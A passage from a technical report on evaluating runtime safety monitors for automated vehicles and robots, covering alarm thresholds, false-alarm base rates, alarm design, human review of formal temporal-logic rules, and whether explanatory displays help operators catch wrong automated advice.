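3. Sort these 99 values and, for a false-alarm limit of 5%, take the 95th lowest as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds the threshold.

If the new run is successful and of the same kind as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. Some designs let the threshold vary during a run. *FailureSpot* (2026) does so because scores rise and fall even in successful runs, while *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps the threshold constant because its tasks differ too much in length.

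*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states the guarantee as a limit on the probability of an alarm during a successful run. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch or how early, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It is also an average over the sets of runs the designers might have recorded, so the threshold from one particular set can produce more false alarms than the limit allows. Podolinsky and colleagues found that a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of their experiments, even on familiar tasks.

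The key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the recorded runs and the new one could swap places without changing their joint probability. Snow, a new camera or a software update can violate it. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the recorded runs that resemble current conditions. Both methods require the designers to know, at least roughly, how conditions will change.

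Podolinsky and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. Their method looks for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms below one limit and the share of failures caught in time above another. If it finds none, it reports that the monitor cannot meet the targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. Where it found a threshold, both limits held in every experiment on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of experiments and the detection limit in 57% to 90%.

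A guarantee can also cover the opposite error, declaring a situation safe when it is not. Hoxha and colleagues calculate a lower bound on robustness that is correct with 90% probability, and declare the situation safe if the bound is not negative. The 90% can apply to one randomly chosen moment or to every moment of a drive at once. In their tests on recorded traffic, this choice made a large difference for one rule, which held 96% of the time. With the single-moment guarantee, one of their monitors declared 85% of moments safe, including about 32% of the moments when the rule was broken. The guarantee still held because the 90% was an average over all moments and the rule was rarely broken. With the whole-drive guarantee, the monitor made no such errors but declared only 52% of moments safe. An evaluator should therefore always ask which guarantee a manufacturer means.

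Anytime-valid methods deal with a different problem. A monitor that checks for trouble hundreds of times per journey has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* keeps a running total of the evidence that a learned barrier function no longer applies. The total starts at 1. At each step the monitor multiplies it by

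1 + *λδ*,

where *δ* is the latest change in the barrier value (which in this design rises with danger) and *λ* is a stake that the monitor fixes before it sees that change. If the barrier function is valid, *δ* is zero or negative on average, so the total should not grow. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the evidence grew by 20% at every step, this would happen at the 17th step. The probability of ever reaching 20 while the barrier function is valid is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks.

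This method needs no recorded runs, but the barrier function must depend on a state that the monitor can observe. The guarantee covers each journey separately, so someone who makes 500 journeys a year could expect up to 25 false alarms, meaning alarms raised while the barrier function is still valid. The method does not predict collisions, and a car can move towards danger without triggering an alarm.

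### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose one case in 1,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 99% of hazardous cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are hazardous and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. If *π* is the share of cases that are hazardous, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

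*πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. A driver who has learned that ten in eleven alarms are false may be slow to respond to a real one.

The share of correct alarms in a trial can therefore be badly misleading, because trials usually contain far more hazards than ordinary driving. In a trial where 9 of the 100 paths were unsafe, 28% of the unsafe-path alarms from the reasoning monitor with Opus 5.5 were correct. If one path in 1,000 were unsafe and both error rates stayed the same, about 0.4% would be correct. Evaluators should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then use the formula to calculate the share of correct alarms at the hazard rate expected on the road.

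When failures are common, a poor monitor can also score well. In one of the real-robot tests by Rajaprakash and colleagues, their improved monitor raised a score combining failures caught and correct alarms from 0.41 to 0.54. A monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73.

### Trading false alarms against warning time

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the alarm then comes later. Suppose the example car's monitor calculates the deceleration needed to stop before the obstacle, *v*²/(2*d*), and raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold *a*. The time between the alarm and the last moment at which full braking still works is

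*t* = (*v*/2)(1/*a* − 1/*b*),

where *b* is the braking limit of 6 m/s². The false-alarm rates in the table are invented and stand for safe approaches in which the car brakes late but normally. The last column assumes that one approach in 1,000 is hazardous and that the monitor catches every hazard.

| Alarm threshold | Distance at the alarm | Warning time | False alarms per 1,000 safe approaches | Alarms that are right |
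|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 129 m | 2.3 s | 40 | 2% |
| 4 m/s² | 96 m | 1.2 s | 10 | 9% |
| 5 m/s² | 77 m | 0.5 s | 1 | 50% |

The most trustworthy alarm leaves the driver half a second to react. Changing the alarm threshold cannot solve this problem, but a monitor with better information can, such as one that receives a warning from a vehicle further ahead.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* measured the effect of earlier alarms in tests on a robot arm. In 180 runs with deliberately introduced faults, the arm left its safe area in 46% when nothing stopped it. Stopping the arm at the alarm reduced this to 36% with a threshold that started high, 22% with a constant threshold and 11% with one that started low. The low start also raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% of runs.

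Waiting for confirmation can also reduce false alarms. With a small language model as the judge, Yu and colleagues found that requiring two mismatches in a row before an alarm increased the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

A single detection rate does not show these differences in timing. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) tested a collision predictor on 200 simulated drives in which a driver had taken over and then crashed. The predictor gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5% of them, but 2 seconds or more in only 58.5%. Because all 200 drives ended in a collision, the test could not measure false alarms. Average detection times can also mislead. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) averages detection time over detected failures only, so a monitor that misses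 most failures can still have a short average detection time.

### What the alarm should contain

The simplest alarm only alerts the operator. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a red steering wheel and the words "Please take over!" appeared, and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. The driver then had to find out what was wrong. That may be reasonable with 30 seconds, but the example car's driver has about 3 seconds to start braking, even if the alarm sounds as soon as the obstacle is detectable.

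A fuller alarm names the broken rule, the evidence and the available actions. For the example car it might read as follows.

- Rule: stopping margin 7 metres, minimum 10.
- Evidence: radar detects a stationary object ahead, camera detects nothing.
- Actions: brake now, left lane occupied.

The evidence behind an alarm matters because so many alarms are false. A driver who knows that an alarm concerns a stationary object ahead can look for the object and dismiss the alarm if the road is plainly clear. An alarm can present this information only if the system's components supply it. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component pass on the evidence for each classification, how uncertain the classification is, and where and when it is valid.

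Research on takeover requests gives some support for alarms that tell the operator more. According to *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, earlier studies found that naming the required action made drivers take over faster, and that describing the hazard improved their situation awareness, as measured by eye movements. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* used a spoken or written prompt that combined the two: "Take over. Road construction ahead. Be aware of vehicles behind you."

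But the example car travels 56 metres while its driver spends two seconds reading a message, so an urgent alarm should give the action first and leave the details for later. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* compared displays that show the reason and the recommended action immediately with displays that add them in stages. Participants watched recorded videos instead of driving, so the results show where they looked and what they preferred, but not whether they would have avoided a crash. Long messages are an even greater problem in a control room, where many alarms may arrive at once.

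The type of monitor limits what the alarm can contain. A rule monitor can name the rule and the size of the violation, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs can report only that the scene is unusual. The failure predictor built by Podolinsky and colleagues also names the likely type of failure, such as a missed grasp. However, on the real robot's unfamiliar task, its first choice was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type. A confident but wrong explanation could misdirect the operator, so an alarm should name a cause only if the monitor has usually identified it correctly in tests.

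### When the monitor should act without waiting for a person

If a person cannot respond in time, the monitor should trigger the safe state itself. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* states this as a rule. Its system compares the time left before the car reaches the minimum safe distance with the time a driver needs to react, take the controls and stabilise the car. If the time left is shorter, the car starts braking or takes other evasive action while warning the driver. If the minimum is the braking distance, the example car has (150 − 64)/27.8 = 3.1 seconds left.

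*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane. That is far too late for a manufacturer to reasonably cite the driver as the safeguard.

The car can also act and call the driver at the same time. If the example car brakes gently at 2 m/s² from 150 metres, full braking can wait up to 5.9 seconds instead of 3.1. A false alarm then causes only a mild slowdown, which the driver can cancel.

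Automatic emergency braking needs stronger evidence because it can cause harm. If the car braked on every alarm from the monitor that is right 9% of the time, it would make about ten needless emergency stops for every justified one, some with a lorry close behind. Yu and colleagues suggest matching the threshold to how disruptive the response is. At their strictest setting, 77% to 88% of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were correct, but it caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches. They consider this suitable for a disruptive response such as a fallback manoeuvre. A lenient setting that caught nearly all mismatches but was usually wrong would suit only a minor response, such as logging the plan for later review.

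Some failures develop too fast even for an automatic response to an alarm. In the robot tests, some faults pushed the arm out of its safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise the alarm. Hazards like these need a safety filter or a physical barrier that acts on every command.

The system also needs a safe state it can reach. A robot arm can lock its joints, but a plane on approach cannot stop, so it has to abort the landing. If there is time and the choice requires judgement, the person should decide, with the safe state as a backup. The simulated car with the 30-second countdown worked this way and stopped by itself when the countdown ended.

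## Testing whether people can read the rules

A filter or monitor enforces whatever rule its engineers wrote, even if it is unsafe. Someone, usually an engineer or a safety assessor, therefore has to read the rule and decide whether it is safe before the car goes on the road. Experiments suggest that readers often get this wrong, even without the time pressure of a moving car. Many researchers have assumed that people can do it well because a formal rule, unlike a neural network, is short and precise.

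Suppose the example car must keep more than 10 metres from any obstacle throughout the next 4 seconds. A car that starts 122 metres from an obstacle and holds its speed of 100 km/h covers 111 metres in that time. It has obeyed the rule, but it is now 11 metres from the obstacle and needs 64 metres to stop. To see that the rule is unsafe, a reader has to think of this case among all the harmless ones the rule also permits. A reader who approves the rule makes a false acceptance, which means judging something safe when it is not.

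### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this kind of judgement with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who did not move. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed the starting positions and a rule in signal temporal logic, the notation for conditions on measured quantities over time. There were three possible answers:

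- the rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins;
- the rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it;
- the rule is invalid, because blue could obey it and still lose.

Participants saw each rule as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. They had practice questions with feedback beforehand, and the researchers paid them extra for correct answers.

On average, participants answered 45% of cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, although even the longest rule had only 49 symbols.

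Participants tended to approve the rules. Most of their answers were right for valid rules but wrong for rules that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. A reader of the 10-metre rule might likewise picture a car that brakes in good time, see that the rule permits it, and stop there. Not every error on a losing rule was a false acceptance, though, because someone who wrongly answered that no plan could obey the rule had still rejected it.

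Participants more familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. The 13 who rated themselves familiar were very confident in their answers, and equally confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. A company that double-checks only the rules its reviewers feel unsure about would therefore miss many of their mistakes.

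The researchers also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal rules. None had tested this on anyone but the authors, and only 3 cited supporting research from the social sciences. Siu told MIT News that the claim might be true in a restricted and abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

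### Drawing example paths

If people approve a rule after imagining one good outcome, making them work through examples might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same main title as the first study, tested this with 55 participants and a similar game. The blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Each participant judged ten rules and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

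A control group judged whether a rule was valid without drawing anything. Two other groups had to draw paths on the grid before answering. Calling a rule valid required three paths that obeyed it and won, and calling it invalid required one path that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule, while the other group received no feedback.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
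|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. With about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an improvement of 10 points, so the exercise may still help. But even the group with feedback got a third of the answers wrong.

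These figures exclude eight people who met the researchers' criteria for having given up, such as averaging less than a minute per question in the control group. Real reviewers can lose patience too, so the published accuracy may be somewhat too high. The researchers also analysed four participants separately because those four had talked through their reasoning aloud.

The paths people drew help explain their mistakes. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But when the rule was unsafe, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had drawn winning paths, as the task required of anyone who meant to answer "valid", and these correct examples could only reinforce the mistake. They needed one losing path that obeyed the rule. One participant looked for such a path by imagining a "suicidal" robot that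 was trying to get caught. Reviewers of the example car's rules could do the same by trying to crash the car without breaking a rule.

Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules. The tendency towards approval in the first experiment may therefore depend on the task, and evaluators should measure it rather than assume it.

### Why the two scores are not comparable

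It is tempting to conclude that people improved from 45% to 65%. But someone guessing at random would get a third of the answers right in the first experiment and half in the second. The usual correction for guessing measures how far a score has moved from chance towards perfection:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance).

This gives (0.45 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 18%, for the first experiment and (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 30%, for the second. Both groups were much closer to guessing than to reliable judgement.

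The correction assumes that a guesser picks every answer equally often. In the first experiment, always picking "valid" would have scored higher than guessing that way, and higher than the average participant. The correction also doesn't account for other differences between the studies. The second study used a different game, excluded people who gave up, and had longer rules, with 43 to 97 symbols, written with words such as "always" and "eventually". The remaining 12-point gap between the corrected scores is therefore not evidence of progress.

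### Common misreadings

Other studies show which parts of a rule people misread. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of signal temporal logic that deals with sequences of states and on/off conditions. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

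The participants were students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some of the logic. The table shows how often their answers were wrong.

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and the most common error was leaving out "always". Suppose an engineer wants the example car to brake whenever the gap falls below 10 metres. Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment of the drive, so the car could satisfy it and still fail to brake for a small gap later.

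Some participants also misread the word "until". In this logic, the rule "the automation steers until the driver takes the wheel" allows the automation to keep steering after the driver takes over, but some participants assumed that formulas of this kind required the first action to stop. A reviewer who made this mistake could approve a car in which the driver and the automation steer against each other. The rule does require the driver to take the wheel eventually. Half of the 2021 students, 9 of the 11 students in 2022 and two of the researchers missed the equivalent requirement when translating similar formulas into English.

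Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of these data in which participants judged whether one sequence satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag game, perhaps because participants had to consider only one sequence and choose between two answers. The students still had more trouble when the sequence broke the formula than when it satisfied it.

Studies of Z, an older language for specifying software, had similar results. According to Siu and colleagues, Rick Vinter and others found in the 1990s that trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when a formula referred to familiar things in the real world. People reading rules about brakes and pedestrians would be prone to this. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

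A later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer had more favourable results. Students on a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of Z's symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. But the scores fell as the questions required more reasoning, so a test of symbol meanings alone will overstate how well people understand a rule.

### How to test the readers

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter. For example, three reviewers might each judge 100 rules, 90 of them valid and 10 invalid.

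| Reviewer | Valid rules accepted | Invalid rules accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "valid" | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% |
| Reads carefully | 80 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 89% |
| Always answers "invalid" | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 10% |

The first reviewer has the highest accuracy but accepted all ten dangerous rules. The careful reviewer scored one point lower but caught nine of them. The third reviewer accepted no dangerous rules but is useless, because they approved nothing and a manufacturer needs some of its rules approved. A report should therefore give both the false acceptance rate (the share of invalid rules that people accept) and the share of valid rules they reject.

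The experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. **Fix the task.** Ask the question that matters in practice, for example whether every approach that obeys the rule avoids a collision. Work out the correct answers by computer beforehand, and state how many answers people can choose from.
2. **Include enough unsafe rules.** Someone who rejects all 10 unsafe rules in a test could still have a true false acceptance rate of 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 unsafe rules without a single false acceptance. Several reviewers can share the work, but their errors may not be independent if they all stumble over the same rule.
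3. **Report false acceptances separately.** Break them down by type of error as well, such as a missing "always" or a rule that ignores speed. Compare the results with those of someone who always gives the same answer.
4. **Record confidence with each answer.** If people are as sure of their false acceptances as of their correct answers, their confidence cannot decide which rules get a second review.
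5. **Test the intended users.** These are the people who will really approve the rules, with the training and software they will have at work and with rules of realistic length.

The second step departs from real conditions, where most of the rules that reach a reviewer may be sound. A reviewer who has approved a long run of good rules may become less alert, and a test in which half the rules are unsafe would not detect this. Siu and colleagues note that their participants had no sense of how often the rules were valid, whereas real users would usually have some idea. One way to address this is to occasionally insert rules known to be unsafe into ordinary review work.

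### How far the results reach

The researchers acknowledge that both experiments had limits. The games were abstract, many participants were complete novices, and everyone took part in a single session, whereas many of the studies in which active exercises helped students lasted a semester or longer. Professional reviewers would also know the machine and face consequences for their mistakes, which might make them more careful.

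However, some of these differences made the task easier for the participants. Winning a game is a much clearer aim than driving safely, and the rules for a real car would be longer and interact. The experiments also provide little evidence about trained readers, because only 13 people in the first study and 7 in the second rated themselves familiar with formal methods. The results are enough to reject the assumption that formal rules are inherently readable, but they do not give an error rate for professional assessors.

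People can do better on an easier task. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used an interface to ask formal questions about a software agent's behaviour and received video clips in reply. They identified relevant questions and understood the answers. Such an interface could help an operator investigate what a learned policy does. But the participants did not have to decide whether a rule excluded every dangerous behaviour, so the study does not contradict the two experiments.

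Researchers have proposed several ways to make that decision easier. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several rules and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply approve. They also suggest pairing rules with example behaviours and borrowing training methods from auditing and quality assurance. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers behaviours that obey the rule by the smallest possible margin.

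Showing reviewers borderline behaviours would help with the 10-metre rule. The approach that ends 11 metres from the obstacle at full speed obeys the rule by only about 1 metre, so a tool might well show it to the reviewer, who would no longer have to imagine it. But a car that stops 11 metres from the obstacle obeys the rule by the same margin and is safe. A tool that showed only this second car would make the rule look good, which is one reason to ask for a diverse set of behaviours, as Hurley and colleagues do.

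*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers two other aids for non-experts: a short explanation that links each part of the formula to the original requirement, and a picture of the formula as a timeline. Both seem sensible, but so did the English text in the capture-the-flag experiment. A manufacturer should therefore show that such aids reduce false acceptances among its own reviewers before relying on them.

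### Labelling behaviours instead of reading formulas

Another approach spares people from reading formulas. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that designers can either write a rule explicitly or have a program learn it from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. If the program learns the rule, the person only has to recognise bad behaviour.

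The closest thing since 2024 to a human test of borderline examples appears to be a tool called PICK, which Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*.

1. The user describes the rule in ordinary English.
2. A language model proposes several candidate formulas, typically about four.
3. The tool finds concrete behaviours on which the candidates disagree and shows them in pairs.
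4. The user accepts or rejects each behaviour, or marks it as unsure.
5. A candidate drops out when two of the user's answers contradict it. The process usually ends with one candidate or with none.

For the example car, one candidate rule might limit only the gap to the obstacle, while another also includes the stopping distance. PICK could then show a car 11 metres from an obstacle at 100 km/h, and the user would reject it without knowing any formal logic.

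In the temporal logic study, 50 online workers with essentially no knowledge of the logic used PICK to solve three problems about coloured lights. They reached the right formula in 56% of cases (84 of 150). In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic scored 43% and 44% on the same problems. These results are not directly comparable, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the online workers chose among three to nine candidates that always included the correct one. The online workers were also clearly ahead on only one of the three problems.

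PICK's tests on other kinds of formal rule had proper control groups, which read the candidate rules and chose one directly. In a problem about patterns for recognising valid dates, none of the candidates was correct, but 32 of the 50 people in the control group (64%) chose one anyway. With PICK, 66% to 70% of people correctly eliminated every candidate. On three problems about who may access computer records and equipment, accuracy was 40% to 46% in the control group and 60% to 70% with PICK, although the improvement was not significant on every problem.

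In the access study, people using PICK were also two to four times as likely to end up with no rule. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and present it only as something to investigate. If further research confirms the difference, it would be a useful property of PICK, because a reviewer left with no rule knows something is wrong, while a subtly wrong rule can stay in use until it causes harm.

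The labelling takes some effort. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports medians of 8 to 13 labels for the temporal logic problems, with more labels when there were more candidates. Judging a few seconds of motorway driving would also take longer than judging a row of coloured lights. PICK mainly searches for differences between candidates, so if every candidate ignored the car's speed, it might never show the behaviour that reveals this flaw.

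Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, deal with this last problem by searching far more candidates, up to 5.1 million. Their program requests labels until it cannot distinguish any remaining candidate from its best guess. It found all 36 target rules, with an average of fewer than seven labels after the first ten. A simulated teacher that never made mistakes supplied the labels, and the researchers leave a human study to future work. Human errors could matter a great deal, because the program discards every formula that conflicts with any label. A single wrong label would therefore eliminate the correct rule, whereas in PICK that normally takes two.

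*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) did involve people, who provided the examples themselves. Each participant arranged coloured objects in a box-packing task eight times, and a program inferred the rule behind the arrangements. Participants then wrote their own version of the rule in the same formal language. Demonstrations suit this task because mistakes in it are harmless. For the example car, the most informative examples are near-collisions, which people would have to label in a simulator.

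*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) automates the approval of formulas that software has translated from English instructions, so no person judges the formula at this stage. One language model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system also repeats the translation from English several times to see whether the formulas agree. It then accepts the formula or declines to give one, using a threshold that limits how often it accepts a wrong formula.

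The limit is a share of all instructions, not of the accepted formulas. With a 5% limit, the system could accept 20 formulas from 100 instructions and still comply if 5 of the 20 were wrong. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the accepted formulas is wrong. The guarantee also covers only whether the translation is faithful. If an engineer asks for the 10-metre rule in plain English, the system can translate it perfectly and the car can still hit the obstacle.

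## Testing whether displays and explanations help during operation

People reviewing a rule can take minutes, but the driver of the example car has only about 3 seconds to start braking. The driver's task is easier in one respect, because the driver only has to judge what this car is doing now, while a reviewer has to consider everything a rule permits. But the driver must also decide when to look at the display, which requires looking away from the road.

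A display that suits a reviewer can be wrong for live use. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a replay tool for a software agent that directs aircraft. Controllers and instructors can step back through each conflict between aircraft and see which strategy the agent chose. The tool is meant for review after a scenario because that much detail would burden controllers needlessly during routine work. Manufacturers should therefore test displays in the conditions in which people will use them.

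### Asking operators what they know

Evaluators can test an operator's situation awareness, which is what the operator perceives, understands and can predict about the current situation. The usual definition, from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, treats these as three levels. Evaluators can turn each level into questions for the driver of the example car.

| Level | Example question |
|---|---|
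| Perception | Is there a vehicle in the lane to your left? |
| Comprehension | Has the car detected the stationary object ahead? |
| Prediction | If you do nothing, will the car brake within 2 seconds? |

In the standard method, the evaluator pauses a simulation at an unexpected moment and blanks the screens. The operator answers a few questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. The evaluator then compares the answers with the simulator's log. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has used a related method in which grid operators from four utilities answered periodic questions from their trainer during simulated events.

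Some answers will be right by luck, so the correct answer to the second and third questions should be "no" about half the time. Pausing to ask questions also changes the driver's behavior. The pause gives the driver time to think, and a driver who has been asked about the left lane will start checking it. Evaluators should therefore count interventions in separate runs without pauses.

### Four outcomes that are easily confused

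A manufacturer that says its display "works" could mean that drivers like it, that they trust the car more, that they can predict what the car will do, or that they override the car only when it is wrong. Questionnaires can measure liking and trust. Testing whether drivers can predict the car's behavior requires questions with correct answers, such as the prediction question above. Only the override measure directly tests the safeguard, and it requires a record of what drivers did when the car was right and when it was wrong.

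Many studies evaluate displays and explanations only with questionnaires. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports that people sorting simulated casualties with a drone's help felt less workload when they had AI support and rated their trust in it highly. Its results cover workload, trust and communication, so they cannot show whether anyone would have noticed a wrong prompt.

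*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) comes closer to testing understanding. Air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, control a simulated sector. The display showed which other aircraft an agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case, the controllers identified a misjudgement and its cause. They saw that Hawk was giving weight to the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the difference was only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". But the researchers had asked the controllers to look for such things and did not count how many errors they missed. The study therefore shows that experts can use the display, but it does not establish how reliably they would do so on shift.

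### How the outcomes diverge

An experiment with 131 students shows why the choice of outcome measure matters. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, each participant had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. A program called the Recommender suggested which vehicle to choose. Its advice was wrong in 25% of missions because it left out or miscalculated a factor such as rain on the route. The researchers set these errors in advance, so no learned policy was involved.

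Each participant completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a detailed one. The detailed display showed how the Recommender had scored each vehicle and which factors it had used. For example, if the Recommender had not factored in rain, the chart had no rain symbol. Some correct advice contained small errors, so that participants could not rely on rejecting advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

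| Average result | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 58 | 61 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in the second row. With the detailed display, participants worked faster, felt less burdened, and trusted and liked the system more, but they were no better at catching its errors. Per 100 missions, they refused about 7 pieces of correct advice with the detailed display, compared with 10 or 11 with the other, and followed about 7 pieces of wrong advice with either. The evidence of each error was on the screen, so detectability was not the link that failed among the five.

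The study's headline measure of accuracy conceals this. It is called sensitivity, and the formula is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of correct advice accepted, *F* is the share of wrong advice accepted, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, which is a real improvement. But if the formula is applied to the group averages, *z*(*H*) rises from 1.08 to 1.34 while −*z*(*F*) barely moves, from 0.58 to 0.61. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting more good advice.

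The participants had also done 20 practice missions without any advice, and chose the right vehicle in about 83% of them. With the basic display they were right in 82% or 83% of missions, and with the detailed one in 86% or 87%. They had more experience by then, so even this comparison probably overstates the benefit of the advice. The experiment did not test whether participants could predict the Recommender's behaviour or measure their situation awareness.

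### Automation bias and persuasive explanations

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, quote a definition of automation bias in which people treat a decision aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They accept wrong advice because they rely on it instead of checking it. People can also accept wrong advice by mistake after checking it carefully, and the two errors look the same in a log of decisions.

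An explanation meant to help people check advice can also make checking seem unnecessary. In the drone task, the detailed display put a green border, for each measure, around the vehicle that the Recommender rated better. Participants could use the chart to look for a missing rain symbol, or just see that the green borders matched the advice. They were generally more inclined to agree with the advice, whether or not it was right, when they had the detailed display.

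In the first of two further experiments with this task, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 73 students wrong advice in 20% of missions. The detailed display again made people more inclined to agree with the advice. It raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. When the researchers pooled six of their experiments, they found that detailed displays helped people accept correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice.

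In these experiments, the detailed display mostly didn't change how often people missed errors, so the results don't show that explanations cause people to follow bad advice. Leaning towards agreement is sensible when most of the advice is right. But Tatasciore and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice, so a manufacturer can't assume that its own explanation is harmless.

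An explanation may be especially persuasive when it matches what operators already believe. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two experiments with an aid for avoiding collisions at sea. In an earlier experiment, people had often ignored the aid when it told them to turn left, because their instructions said to turn right and pass behind the other ship. After the researchers built this rule into the aid's calculations and explained it in the instructions, people followed the aid much more often. Following the aid helps when it is right, but compliance is a poor measure of safety when the aid can be wrong. Because the aid and the instructions changed together, the increase cannot be credited to the explanation alone.

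### Designs that may do better

A display can show details only on request, on the theory that someone who asks for information will read it properly. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in both of their experiments. Participants chose the detailed display in only 39% and 43% of missions, although there was no penalty for doing so, and 21 of the 88 people in the second experiment never opened it. Participants chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

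Showing the system's uncertainty is another common proposal. In the experiment with 131 students, about half also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. The labels were accurate, but this group did no better overall than the group without them.

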